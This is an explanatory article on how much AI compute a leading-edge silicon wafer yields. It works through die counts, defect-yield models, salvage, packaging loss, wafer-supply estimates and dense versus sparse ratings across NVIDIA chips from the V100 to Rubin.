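# Growth in AI compute per leading-edge wafer across process nodes

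## Why compute per wafer matters when wafers are scarce

AI accelerators are chips specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Manufacturers print many copies of the same chip on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. Compute per wafer is the combined peak speed of all the working accelerator chips from one wafer.

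Compute per wafer matters when wafers are scarce because wafer output grows far more slowly than sales of AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, put the expansion of the most advanced production lines at about 15% a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore has to come from AI firms taking wafers that would have become phone and PC chips, or from each wafer yielding more compute.

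### From wafer to package

NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, is a convenient example because it contains a single logic chip. NVIDIA designs the chip and sends the layout to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. The design has to suit a particular process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N7, N5 or N3. The H100 uses 4N, a member of the N5 family. A lower number means a newer node with smaller transistors, but the number does not measure any length on the chip.

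TSMC builds the circuit up in layers. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, explains that for each pattern, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light onto it through a mask that works like a stencil, and etches away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A lithography machine exposes the wafer one section at a time, scanning a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm before moving to the next position. This maximum area of 858 square mm is called the reticle limit, and an ordinary chip can't be larger.

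A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Testing identifies the faulty ones, and the share that works well enough to sell is the yield. TSMC mounts each good H100 die beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory chips layered vertically to supply data to the logic die quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM on their own wafers. The finished assembly of logic and memory is the package, which is what buyers mean by "a GPU".

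Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the rate, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. Total processing performance (TPP) accounts for this by multiplying the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Dean gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800, or 19.4 per square mm of die. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a die area of about 814 square mm, which is 95% of the reticle limit, so NVIDIA had almost no room left to make the die larger.

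### Why lithography machines could cap the supply

The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use, and every leading-edge wafer has to go through them many times. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 20 EUV passes for a 3 nm wafer. Patel assumes that a machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes a year, enough for just under 30,000 such wafers. Memory production uses the same machines. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips requires 1.1 million passes for the 3 nm wafers and around 2 million in total, including memory and the other chips. A chip maker's output of leading-edge wafers is limited by the machine hours it has, and however much money it has, it cannot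 buy machines faster than ASML builds them. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines and planned 30% more for 2027. By October its chief executive expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

The cap can rise somewhat, since ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. Wafer supply did not limit AI in the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Patel expects ASML's machines to become the constraint by 2028 or 2029, and the case for counting compute per wafer depends on that forecast being roughly right.

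### The growth identity

The compute that the industry adds in a year is a product of three quantities:

new AI compute = leading-edge wafers × AI share of wafers × compute per wafer

Dividing one year by the year before gives the growth identity:

growth in new AI compute = growth in wafers × growth in the AI share of wafers × growth in compute per wafer

Each growth term is a multiplier, so 10% growth enters as 1.1.

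In a hypothetical year, the world makes 1,000,000 leading-edge wafers, AI chips take 20% of them, and each AI wafer yields 50 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). New AI compute is 200,000 × 50, or 10 million petaFLOP/s. The next year, wafer production rises to 1,100,000, the AI share to 30% and compute per wafer to 70 petaFLOP/s, so new AI compute is 330,000 × 70, or 23.1 million petaFLOP/s. The three increases multiply (1.1 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.31), so new AI compute grows by 131%, compared with the 100% obtained by wrongly adding the percentages (10 + 50 + 40).

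Unlike the other factors in the formula, AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%. From 30% it can grow at most 3.3-fold, and phones and PCs will presumably keep some wafers. Once the share stops rising, growth in the example drops to 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54× a year, even though wafer production and compute per wafer are still growing as fast as before.

Dean's April 2025 forecast used only two factors. It assumed annual growth of 1.35x in chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of die area, and 1.65x in chip production, which combines the number of wafers with the AI share. Together they give growth of about 2.2x a year. Dean expected production growth to slow to around 1.25x after 2027, when wafers would become the limit. If efficiency growth stayed at 1.35x, overall growth would then fall to about 1.7x. Treating wafers and AI share separately makes such a slowdown easier to foresee, because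 the share can't keep rising indefinitely.

The terms also have to match one another, and in practice this is where estimates go wrong:

- Compute per wafer must be the average over all the AI wafers of the year, older designs included. The newest chip alone gives too high a figure.
- The number format must stay the same from one year to the next.
- New compute is what the industry adds, not what stands in data centres. If the installed stock in the example was 30 million petaFLOP/s after the first year, the second year's 23.1 million raises it by 77%, while new compute grew by 131%.
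- Chips reach customers some time after the factory prints them. Epoch AI puts the lag for logic dies at roughly 16 weeks, so the accelerators of early January come from the wafers of September.

### Two ways to break down compute per wafer

For a chip that already exists, the easiest route is to count dies:

compute per wafer = working dies per wafer × FLOP/s per die

A wafer with 60 working dies of 1 petaFLOP/s each provides 60 petaFLOP/s. The FLOP/s per die is the package's FLOP/s, listed on its specification sheet, divided by the number of logic dies inside. The size of the die determines how many fit on the wafer. Analysts have to estimate yield, the share of dies that work, because neither TSMC nor the chip designers publish it.

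The die count is good for measurement and poor for explanation. If the next chip manages 1.4 petaFLOP/s per die, the formula registers a 40% gain and gives no hint of whether another one will follow. For that it helps to break the same quantity down by power:

compute per wafer = energy efficiency × watts per square mm × working silicon area

Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt. Suppose that each of the 60 dies measures 800 square mm and draws 800 watts. The working area is then 48,000 square mm, the power density is 1 watt per square mm, and the efficiency is 10^15 ÷ 800, or 1.25 × 10^12 operations per joule. Multiplying these three figures gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 60 petaFLOP/s, as before.

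The power breakdown is useful for projection because one of its terms, wafer area, is nearly fixed. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square mm on every process node, and faulty dies and edge waste can only reduce the usable part. Lasting growth has to come from higher efficiency (more operations per joule) or higher power density (more watts per square millimetre). Engineers can say something about the prospects for both, since efficiency depends on transistors and circuit design, and power density depends on power delivery and cooling. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 and power density by 1.1 while usable area stays constant, compute per wafer grows by a factor of 1.43.

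Published power figures usually cover the whole package, including memory. Using them for the logic die does not affect the product of efficiency and power density, because the watts cancel, but it can distort how much each factor appears to contribute. If memory takes a larger share of the power in the new chip than in the old one, these figures will understate the logic die's efficiency gain and overstate its increase in power density.

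### Compute per package, per dollar and per watt

Chip companies advertise the speed of a package. That number can double without any extra compute coming out of the wafer, because a designer can simply put two dies in the package where there was one. With the same invented wafer, and no losses in packaging:

| | One die per package | Two dies per package |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 60 | 60 |
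| PetaFLOP/s per die | 1 | 1 |
| PetaFLOP/s per package | 1 | 2 |
| Packages per wafer | 60 | 30 |
| PetaFLOP/s per wafer | 60 | 60 |

Something close to this happened between NVIDIA's H100 and its B200, which has two dies. Dean puts them at 1 and 2.5 petaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so the package became 2.5 times as fast but each die only 1.25 times as fast. For the Rubin generation, which had not yet been released, Dean projected six times the speed of an H100, then divided by 2.4 to account for the larger total die area, which gave a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Using the sixfold figure in the growth identity would overstate growth in compute per wafer by a factor of 2.4. Huawei also went from one die to two in its Ascend line because, according to Patel, it can improve its packaging faster than it can shrink its transistors.

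Data moves faster between two dies in one package than between separate packages, so the pair may do more useful work at the same peak speed, but it still uses twice the silicon of a single die. Because recent packages hold more silicon than early ones did, the long-run trend in speed per chip, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015, can't go directly into the identity.

Counts of chips sold are misleading in a similar way. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that the total compute of the chips shipped doubled. This implies that compute per chip rose by about 20%. How much of that was a gain per wafer depends on the die area in each package, which shipment figures do not include.

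Compute per dollar is the relevant measure for a buyer with a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as NVIDIA's 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But prices include profit margins, so a price cut by NVIDIA would raise compute per dollar without changing how much compute each wafer yields.

Compute per watt matters most to the owner of a data centre with a fixed power supply. It is also the efficiency term in the power breakdown, so it contributes to compute per wafer, but one can rise while the other falls. Running a chip at a lower clock speed generally gives more operations per joule but fewer per second. That may suit an operator who is short of electricity, but one who is short of chips will want a higher clock speed.

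### The order of the estimate

The number of working dies on a wafer depends on die size and yield. Multiplying that number by the FLOP/s of one die, in one number format, gives peak compute per wafer, and repeating the calculation for successive chips gives its growth. That growth can then be split between the manufacturing process and the design of the chip. The split matters because some sources of past gains will not last. Epoch AI, for instance, thinks chip designers have already taken most of the easy gains from number formats with fewer bits.

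Peak figures then need to be corrected because processors running real workloads spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Dean assumes that training runs reach 40% of the peak. This correction should come before projecting compute per wafer forward and multiplying it by the growth in the number of wafers and in the share used for AI.

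## Counting the working chips on a wafer

Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer, about 70,700 square mm, by the 814 square mm of an H100 die gives 86 dies. The wafer holds fewer whole dies than that because many of the rectangular positions around the rim hang over its round edge. Some of the whole dies are defective, and packaging ruins a few more.

### Whole dies per wafer

The usual formula starts from the simple division and subtracts an allowance for the rim:

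dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. In the second term, πd is the wafer's circumference and √(2A) is the diagonal of a square die, so the term approximates the number of dies that the edge cuts through. For the H100, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63.5, or 63 whole dies.

Factories can't use the outermost few millimetres of the wafer either. Epoch AI allows for 3 mm of edge loss in its model for converting chip sales into wafers. That reduces d to 294 mm and the result to 83.4 − 22.9 = 60.5, or 60 dies. Strictly, A should include the strip the saw removes between dies, but the strip hardly matters for a die this large.

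The shape of the die matters more. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, tested several such formulas against exact counts for dies of various areas and proportions, and published coefficients that make them more accurate. For a single chip, the dies are easy to count exactly. A die of 26 by 31.3 mm has the H100's area. With one die at the centre of the wafer and the same 3 mm edge loss, the middle row holds 11 dies and the four rows on each side hold 9, 9, 7 and 3, for a total of 67. The formula is about 10% too low for that shape. Cerebras, which makes a wafer-sized AI chip, compares it with an H100-like GPU in *100x Defect Tolerance* and assumes 72 dies per wafer for the GPU, which looks too high.

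For growth rates, a consistent counting method matters more than an exact count. Using the same formula for the old and new chips cancels most of the error if their dies are similar in size. The examples below use 60 chips per wafer.

### Defect density and yield

A defect is any physical flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a stray particle that connects two wires. Defect density, D, is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the die area gives the average number per die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die of 8.14 square centimetres has 0.81 defects on average. Some dies have two or three defects and others have none, so fewer than 81% of dies are bad. Calculating the share with none requires an assumption about how defects scatter.

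The Poisson model assumes that defects land independently and are equally likely to land anywhere:

yield = e^(−DA)

For the H100 die this is e^(−0.814), or 44%.

Real defects tend to cluster. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from Berkeley, explains why this makes the Poisson model too pessimistic for large dies: when several defects land on the same die they spoil only that one, and more of the others escape. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with the problem by letting the defect density itself vary. In the usual version of the Murphy model it ranges from zero to twice the average, and values near the average are the most likely:

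yield = [(1 − e^(−DA)) ÷ DA]²

At the same average density of 0.1, the yield comes out at 47%.

The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, α, which is smaller when defects cluster more strongly:

yield = (1 + DA ÷ α)^(−α)

The result is close to Poisson when α is 10 or above, and close to Murphy when α is 5. Published values of α differ. The textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* uses a formula equivalent to α = 2, which gives the H100 die a yield of 51%. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) quotes α = 10 for a 7 nm process, which would give 46%. Leachman considers the negative binomial potentially the most accurate model for large dies, provided there is factory data to estimate α. Without such data, engineers often use Murphy, which is a sensible default for an outside analyst.

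The choice of model matters little on a clean process and a good deal on a dirty one. For an 814 square mm die, the share with no defects is:

| Defects per square cm | Average defects per die | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 1.63 | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Defect density is highest when a node is new and falls as the factory finds and fixes the causes. At 0.5 defects per square cm, the Murphy model predicts that three or four of the 60 H100-sized dies on a wafer will be flawless. At the same density, 62% of phone-sized dies of 100 square mm would be flawless, which helps explain why phone chips usually reach a new node before AI accelerators do.

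These models cover only random defects. Factories also lose dies to systematic problems, such as films of uneven thickness near the wafer's edge. In one of Leachman's examples, the average yield of 43.1% is the product of a 51.8% random-defect yield and an 83.2% systematic yield. A calculation that uses only defect density will therefore somewhat overestimate yield.

### Published defect densities for N5, N3 and N2

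TSMC rarely gives absolute defect densities, but in 2019 it announced 0.09 defects per square cm for N7, three quarters after volume production began. According to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, TSMC then showed that N5 had a lower defect density than N7 at the same stage of development. Cerebras cites a reported 0.001 defects per square mm for TSMC's 5 nm process, which is 0.1 per square cm. Cerebras competes with NVIDIA and does not say who reported the figure, but it is consistent with TSMC's figure for N7, and 0.1 is a reasonable central value for the mature N5 family.

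For N3 and N2 the evidence is mostly relative. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a chart that TSMC showed in April 2025, which tracks each node's defect density from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after but gives no absolute values. TSMC said that N2, then two quarters from mass production, had fewer defects than N3, N5 or N7 had at the same stage. On the article's more cautious reading of the curves, N2's defect density started above N5's and then fell about as fast as N3's. By 2026 N2 was in volume production and, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, TSMC told its technology symposium that the yield was still ahead of N3's at the same stage. It seems safe to assume that N2 will mature at least as quickly as N3 did, but the number of defects per square centimetre on either node remains a guess.

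Academic models rely on assumed defect densities, which vary widely. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of multi-die chips, uses 0.5 defects per square cm for 3 nm in most of its studies. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) uses 0.15 in its example of a large accelerator die. Under the Murphy model, an H100-sized die would yield 6% at 0.5 defects per square cm and 33% at 0.15. Because data are scarce, it is better to carry a range through the calculation, as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) does for each process node.

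News stories more often report yield as a percentage. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) mentions reports that Samsung's 2 nm yield had reached the mid-50s. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* reproduces a post in which Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, objects that such percentages are meaningless without the die size. Under the Poisson model, a 55% yield implies 0.6 defects per square cm for a 100 square mm die but 0.07 for an 814 square mm die. The first process would be nearly useless for large AI chips, while the second would be excellent.

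### Salvage: selling dies with defects

At 0.1 defects per square cm, more than half of all H100 dies have at least one defect. NVIDIA can still sell many of them because a GPU consists largely of identical processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100 die has 144 of these blocks, and the main version, SXM5, needs only 132, so NVIDIA can switch off up to 12 blocks that contain defects. Intel did the same with its two-core Core Duo of 2006, which it sold as the Core Solo when one core was faulty (Willison, 2025).

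*Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-sized chip design, gives a formula for the yield of a chip with spare blocks. If y is the probability that one block works, the probability that at least 132 of 144 work is:

sum over i from 132 to 144 of C(144, i) × y^i × (1 − y)^(144 − i)

C(144, i) is the number of ways to choose which i blocks work. This illustration assumes that the blocks take up half of the H100 die and that any defect in the other half, which holds parts such as shared memory and external connections, ruins the die. Each block then covers 2.8 square mm and has a 0.28% chance of a defect. An average die has 0.4 faulty blocks, and the chance of more than 12 is negligible. Only the other half of the die has to be free of defects, and the probability of that under the Poisson model is e^(−0.407), or 67%. In this example, salvage raises the share of sellable dies from 44% to 67%.

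The true figure may be higher, since designers also build spare capacity into memory and internal wiring. If these spares compensated for half of the dangerous defects in the second half of the die, the sellable share would be 82%. Epoch AI assumes that die yields at advanced nodes are typically between 50% and 85%, with larger dies near the bottom of that range. Without salvage, the yield of an H100-sized die at 0.1 defects per square cm would be below 50%.

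Salvage reduces the computing power of each chip. Every SXM5 H100 has 132 active blocks, so even a flawless die has 12 of its 144 blocks, or 8%, disabled. Selling only flawless dies would give 26.6 chips per wafer with 144 blocks each, or about 3,830 blocks. With salvage, the wafer provides 39.9 chips with 132 blocks each, or about 5,270 blocks, which is 38% more usable compute.

Salvage adds little for a die of 100 square mm on the same process, because about 90% of such dies are flawless. It adds much more near the reticle limit, and on a new node it can decide whether a product is viable. At 0.5 defects per square cm, sellable yield in the example is 13% with salvage and 2% without. The extreme case is Cerebras' WSE-3, a single chip of 46,225 square mm that takes up most of a wafer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives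 an expected 46 defects per chip, so a flawless one would practically never occur. Cerebras divides the chip into 970,000 tiny cores, so that each defect disables very little area, and routes data around the faulty cores.

Salvage also hides the defect rate from outsiders. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* ran a test program on an H100 that recorded which blocks did the work, and found 132. The count does not show where the other 12 are, and nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how many were faulty.

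### Packaging loss and the conversion to wafers

A working die can still go to waste in packaging. TSMC's process for this step is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and if the assembly fails, the dies in it are lost. Epoch AI's formula for the number of logic wafers behind a given number of accelerators takes this into account:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

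Units here are finished packages. If each package contains several logic dies, the number of units must first be multiplied by the number of dies per package. Epoch AI makes the same adjustment in its figure for dies per wafer.

Making one million H100s requires about 25,600 wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 67% and a packaging yield of 97% (1,000,000 ÷ (60 × 0.67 × 0.97)). One million packages with two such dies each would require about 51,300 wafers.

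Packaging yield contributes little to the uncertainty. Epoch AI puts it at 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the older packaging process that TSMC used for the H100. The more complex CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA adopted for its two-die Blackwell chips, had problems at first, and Epoch AI still models its yield as slightly lower. In August 2026 a TSMC vice president said that even packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit were consistently yielding over 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

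Die yield matters far more. As it rises from 50% to 85%, the range Epoch AI uses, the number of wafers needed for a million H100s falls from 34,400 to 20,200. A maturing process can therefore add a lot of compute per wafer without any change to the chip. If defect density falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per square cm, the sellable yield in the salvage example rises from 44% to 67%, which gives about 50% more chips per wafer. Forecasters can't count on this continuing, because a yield of 67% can rise by at most another factor of 1.5 before it reaches 100%.

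### Inferring wafer supply from TSMC's revenue

TSMC discloses its revenue from each node but not how many wafers it makes. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, which gives a global total of about 445,000. The same method, with a price of $17,500, gives 640,000 wafers for the 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm variants. For all of 2025, the estimates total about 1.4 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.4 million at 5 nm.

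The price is the weak point, since customers pay different amounts and TSMC doesn't publish its prices. Epoch AI's price range for a 3 nm wafer is $17,000 to $22,000, which would put TSMC's fourth-quarter output between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. Elsewhere in the same methodology, Epoch AI uses a price of about $19,000 per wafer to cost 3 nm dies, which would raise the count here by 5%. A separate estimate by SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, offers some reassurance, putting TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter at 385,000 wafers. Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025. A fixed price that is slightly too low could explain the gap.

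Quarterly comparisons must also account for the lag between wafer shipments and chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC ships the finished wafer and records the revenue about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, so it assigns 77% of the wafers behind a quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter. Wafers used for unsold chips must be added too. NVIDIA reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. The H200 uses the same logic die as the H100, so at the yields above, those chips had used about 18,000 wafers that sales figures don't include.

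### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to confuse packages with dies. Multiplying the number of working dies on a wafer by the FLOP/s of a two-die package doubles the estimate of compute per wafer.

Calculating the share of flawless dies from a defect density and multiplying it by the H100's advertised speed understates compute per wafer, because it leaves out salvaged dies. In the salvage example, 44% of dies are flawless but 67% are usable, so the estimate is a third too low. Multiplying the advertised speed by 132/144 to account for salvage is also a mistake, because that speed already reflects 132 blocks.

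Mistakes with units are easy to make and can cause large errors. WikiChip gives a worked example in which a die of 360 square mm yields 84% at 0.5 defects per square cm. The Poisson model gives 17% at that density and 84% at 0.05, so the density in the example is probably missing a zero.

Some accelerators have separate input/output dies, which move data in and out of the package. They add no FLOP/s, but they use leading-edge wafers if the manufacturer makes them on a leading-edge node. Suppose the two-die package above also had two input/output dies of 200 square mm each. About 293 of those fit on a wafer, and at 0.1 defects per square cm, 82% of them would have no defects. A million packages would then need another 8,600 wafers, which adds 17% to the 51,300 for the compute dies. Input/output dies made on an older node add to the package's cost but not to the count of leading-edge wafers.

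In news about AI chips, "wafers" often means packaging wafers. In CoWoS, the dies and memory sit on a larger piece of silicon called an interposer, and TSMC processes many interposers together on separate 300 mm wafers. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used about 377,000 of these packaging wafers in 2025, which is not the number of GPU wafers it used. An interposer that carries one H100-sized die and six memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm covers at least 1,540 square mm, so at most about 27 fit on a wafer by the usual formula. A million such packages need around 38,000 packaging wafers but only 25,600 logic wafers, so counting packaging wafers as logic wafers would overstate the demand for leading-edge silicon by about half.

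## Calculating compute per wafer from 12 nm to 3 nm

An H100 die peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. With about 40 sellable dies per wafer, as in the salvage example, a wafer of H100s provides about 40 petaFLOP/s. Repeating this calculation for NVIDIA's flagship chips from 2017 to 2026 shows compute per wafer growing 1.36× a year. For the same chips, the estimate can range from 1.2× to almost 2× a year, depending on the number format and the starting year. Most of the effort goes into finding comparable FLOP/s figures, because NVIDIA publishes several for every chip.

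### Dense and sparse ratings

NVIDIA's GPUs do most of their AI work in tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices. A chip's peak rate assumes that every tensor core is busy in every clock cycle. According to NVIDIA's presentation of the B200's design (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), each H100 streaming multiprocessor can do 2,048 multiply-accumulates per cycle in a 16-bit format. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The H100 has 132 active multiprocessors, so it performs 2,048 × 2 × 132, or about 541,000 operations per cycle. To reach 989 trillion operations per second, it has to run at 1.83 billion cycles per second.

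That figure is the dense rating, which applies to any matrix. Since the A100 in 2020, NVIDIA has also published a sparse rating for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero, so it finishes in half the time. The sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which makes it twice the dense rating on the A100, H100 and B200.

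Few developers of large models prune them to fit this pattern, so the dense rating is the better basis for compute per wafer. However, the sparse rating is often more prominent. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16 (one teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), with an asterisk marking the figure as sparse. Comparing this figure with the A100's dense rating of 312 teraFLOP/s would give a 6.3-fold improvement, but the dense ratings differ by a factor of 3.2.

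The B200's rating needs the same correction. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP/s of BF16 compute for the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. That is 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU with sparsity and 2.5 without. Each GPU package contains two logic dies, so the dense rate is 1.25 petaFLOP/s per die.

### TPP and H100-equivalents

US export controls on AI chips use total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak rate times the number of bits. TPP counts only dense operations and takes the highest value across formats. The H100 has the same TPP, about 15,800, in BF16 (989 × 16) and the 8-bit format FP8 (1,979 × 8).

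Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, breaks this pattern. Its dense rate per package is 4 petaFLOP/s in BF16 and 17.5 in FP8, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes the chip more than four times as fast. The TPP per die is 32,000 in BF16 and 70,000 in FP8. Doubling the BF16 rate, as the usual rule suggests, would underestimate Rubin's FP8 rate by more than half.

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but this weighting is only a convention. A developer who gets equally good results with 4-bit numbers gains more from a fast 4-bit chip than its TPP indicates, while one whose software needs 16 bits may gain much less.

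An H100-equivalent has the same weakness. It expresses an amount of compute as the number of H100s that would match it, so the answer depends on the rate compared:

| Basis of comparison | H100-equivalents per Rubin package |
|---|---|
| BF16 on both chips | 4.0 |
| FP8 on both chips, or TPP | 8.8 |
| 4-bit on Rubin, FP8 on the H100 | 17.7 |

The last comparison pairs each chip's fastest rate, and the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point format, so the ratio mixes a hardware improvement with a change in number format. A total in H100-equivalents is hard to interpret without its number format. Calculating compute per wafer also requires halving each value in the table, since a Rubin package has two logic dies and an H100 has one.

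### Rubin's 4-bit rate

NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, with shipments due in the second half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Published figures for its speed in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, include 50, 35, 33 and 25 petaFLOP/s. The dense figure is 35 petaFLOP/s for the package, or 17.5 per die.

The chip's two rates, which NVIDIA labels inference (50) and training (35), differ because the first is sparse and the second is dense, according to the footnotes to NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The rack totals match these rates, since 3,600 ÷ 72 is 50 and 2,520 ÷ 72 is 35.

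The older figure of 33 comes from *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), which gave 33.3 petaFLOP/s dense and 50 sparse. NVIDIA's later specifications list a slightly higher dense rate and the same sparse rate.

It is easy to get 25 petaFLOP/s by halving 50, but this assumes that sparse ratings are always double dense ones, which is not true for Rubin. Dividing the rack's 3,600 petaFLOP/s by 144 also gives 25, which is a valid sparse rate per die but is 43% above the dense rate per die. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* explains that NVIDIA first named the rack NVL144 after its 144 logic dies, then went back to counting its 72 packages.

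The number 17.5 can also be confusing because it is both the package's dense FP8 rate and a single die's dense NVFP4 rate.

NVIDIA's claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference performance compares a sparse rating for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell. The GB200 rack's NVFP4 ratings are 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 720 dense, or 20 and 10 per GPU, so the Blackwell figure is dense. The gain is 3.5-fold when both ratings are dense and 2.5-fold when both are sparse. A chart of inference throughput in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet has a similar mismatch, which a note under the chart discloses.

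The dense rating is the safer basis for comparing generations. Rubin arguably deserves some credit for its sparse rate, though, because the chip can create the necessary zeros while it runs, so developers do not have to prune the model beforehand. According to NVIDIA's description of the architecture, the chip does this in attention, the step in which a language model weighs the pieces of text in its context against one another. It calculates the attention scores with a dense multiplication, compresses them so that at most two of every four remain, and then uses the sparse rate for the next multiplication. Only the second multiplication can run faster than the dense rate, and the overall benefit will vary with the workload.

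NVIDIA called the June figures preliminary. Its current specifications list the same compute rates but lower the memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second.

### Five generations of NVIDIA chips

The table uses dense ratings throughout and assumes 40 working dies per wafer in every generation.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
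| TSMC process | 12 nm | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Die area, square mm | 815 | 826 | 814 | about 800–858 | about 800–858 |
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit teraFLOP/s per die | 125 | 312 | 989 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Lowest floating-point format | FP16 | FP16, BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 |
| TeraFLOP/s per die in that format | 125 | 312 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| TPP per die | 2,000 | 5,000 | 15,800 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
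| **16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer** | 5 | 12.5 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| **PetaFLOP/s per wafer in lowest format** | 5 | 12.5 | 79 | 200 | 700 |
| **TPP per wafer** | 80,000 | 200,000 | 630,000 | 800,000 | 2,800,000 |

At 40 dies per wafer, Rubin provides 80 petaFLOP/s per wafer in BF16 (2 petaFLOP/s per die) and 700 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 (17.5 petaFLOP/s per die). The A100 also processes 8-bit integers at 624 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP as its 16-bit rate.

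The V100's die area comes from Larkin's slides, *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (2018), and its speed from NVIDIA's datasheet. The slides round the speed to 120 teraFLOP/s, and the datasheet also lists 112 for a slower version that fits an ordinary server slot. The A100's area comes from a magazine article on Readly (2024). NVIDIA (2022) confirms the H100's area of 814 square mm, but the speeds in that announcement are preliminary and rounded up to 1,000 and 2,000 teraFLOP/s.

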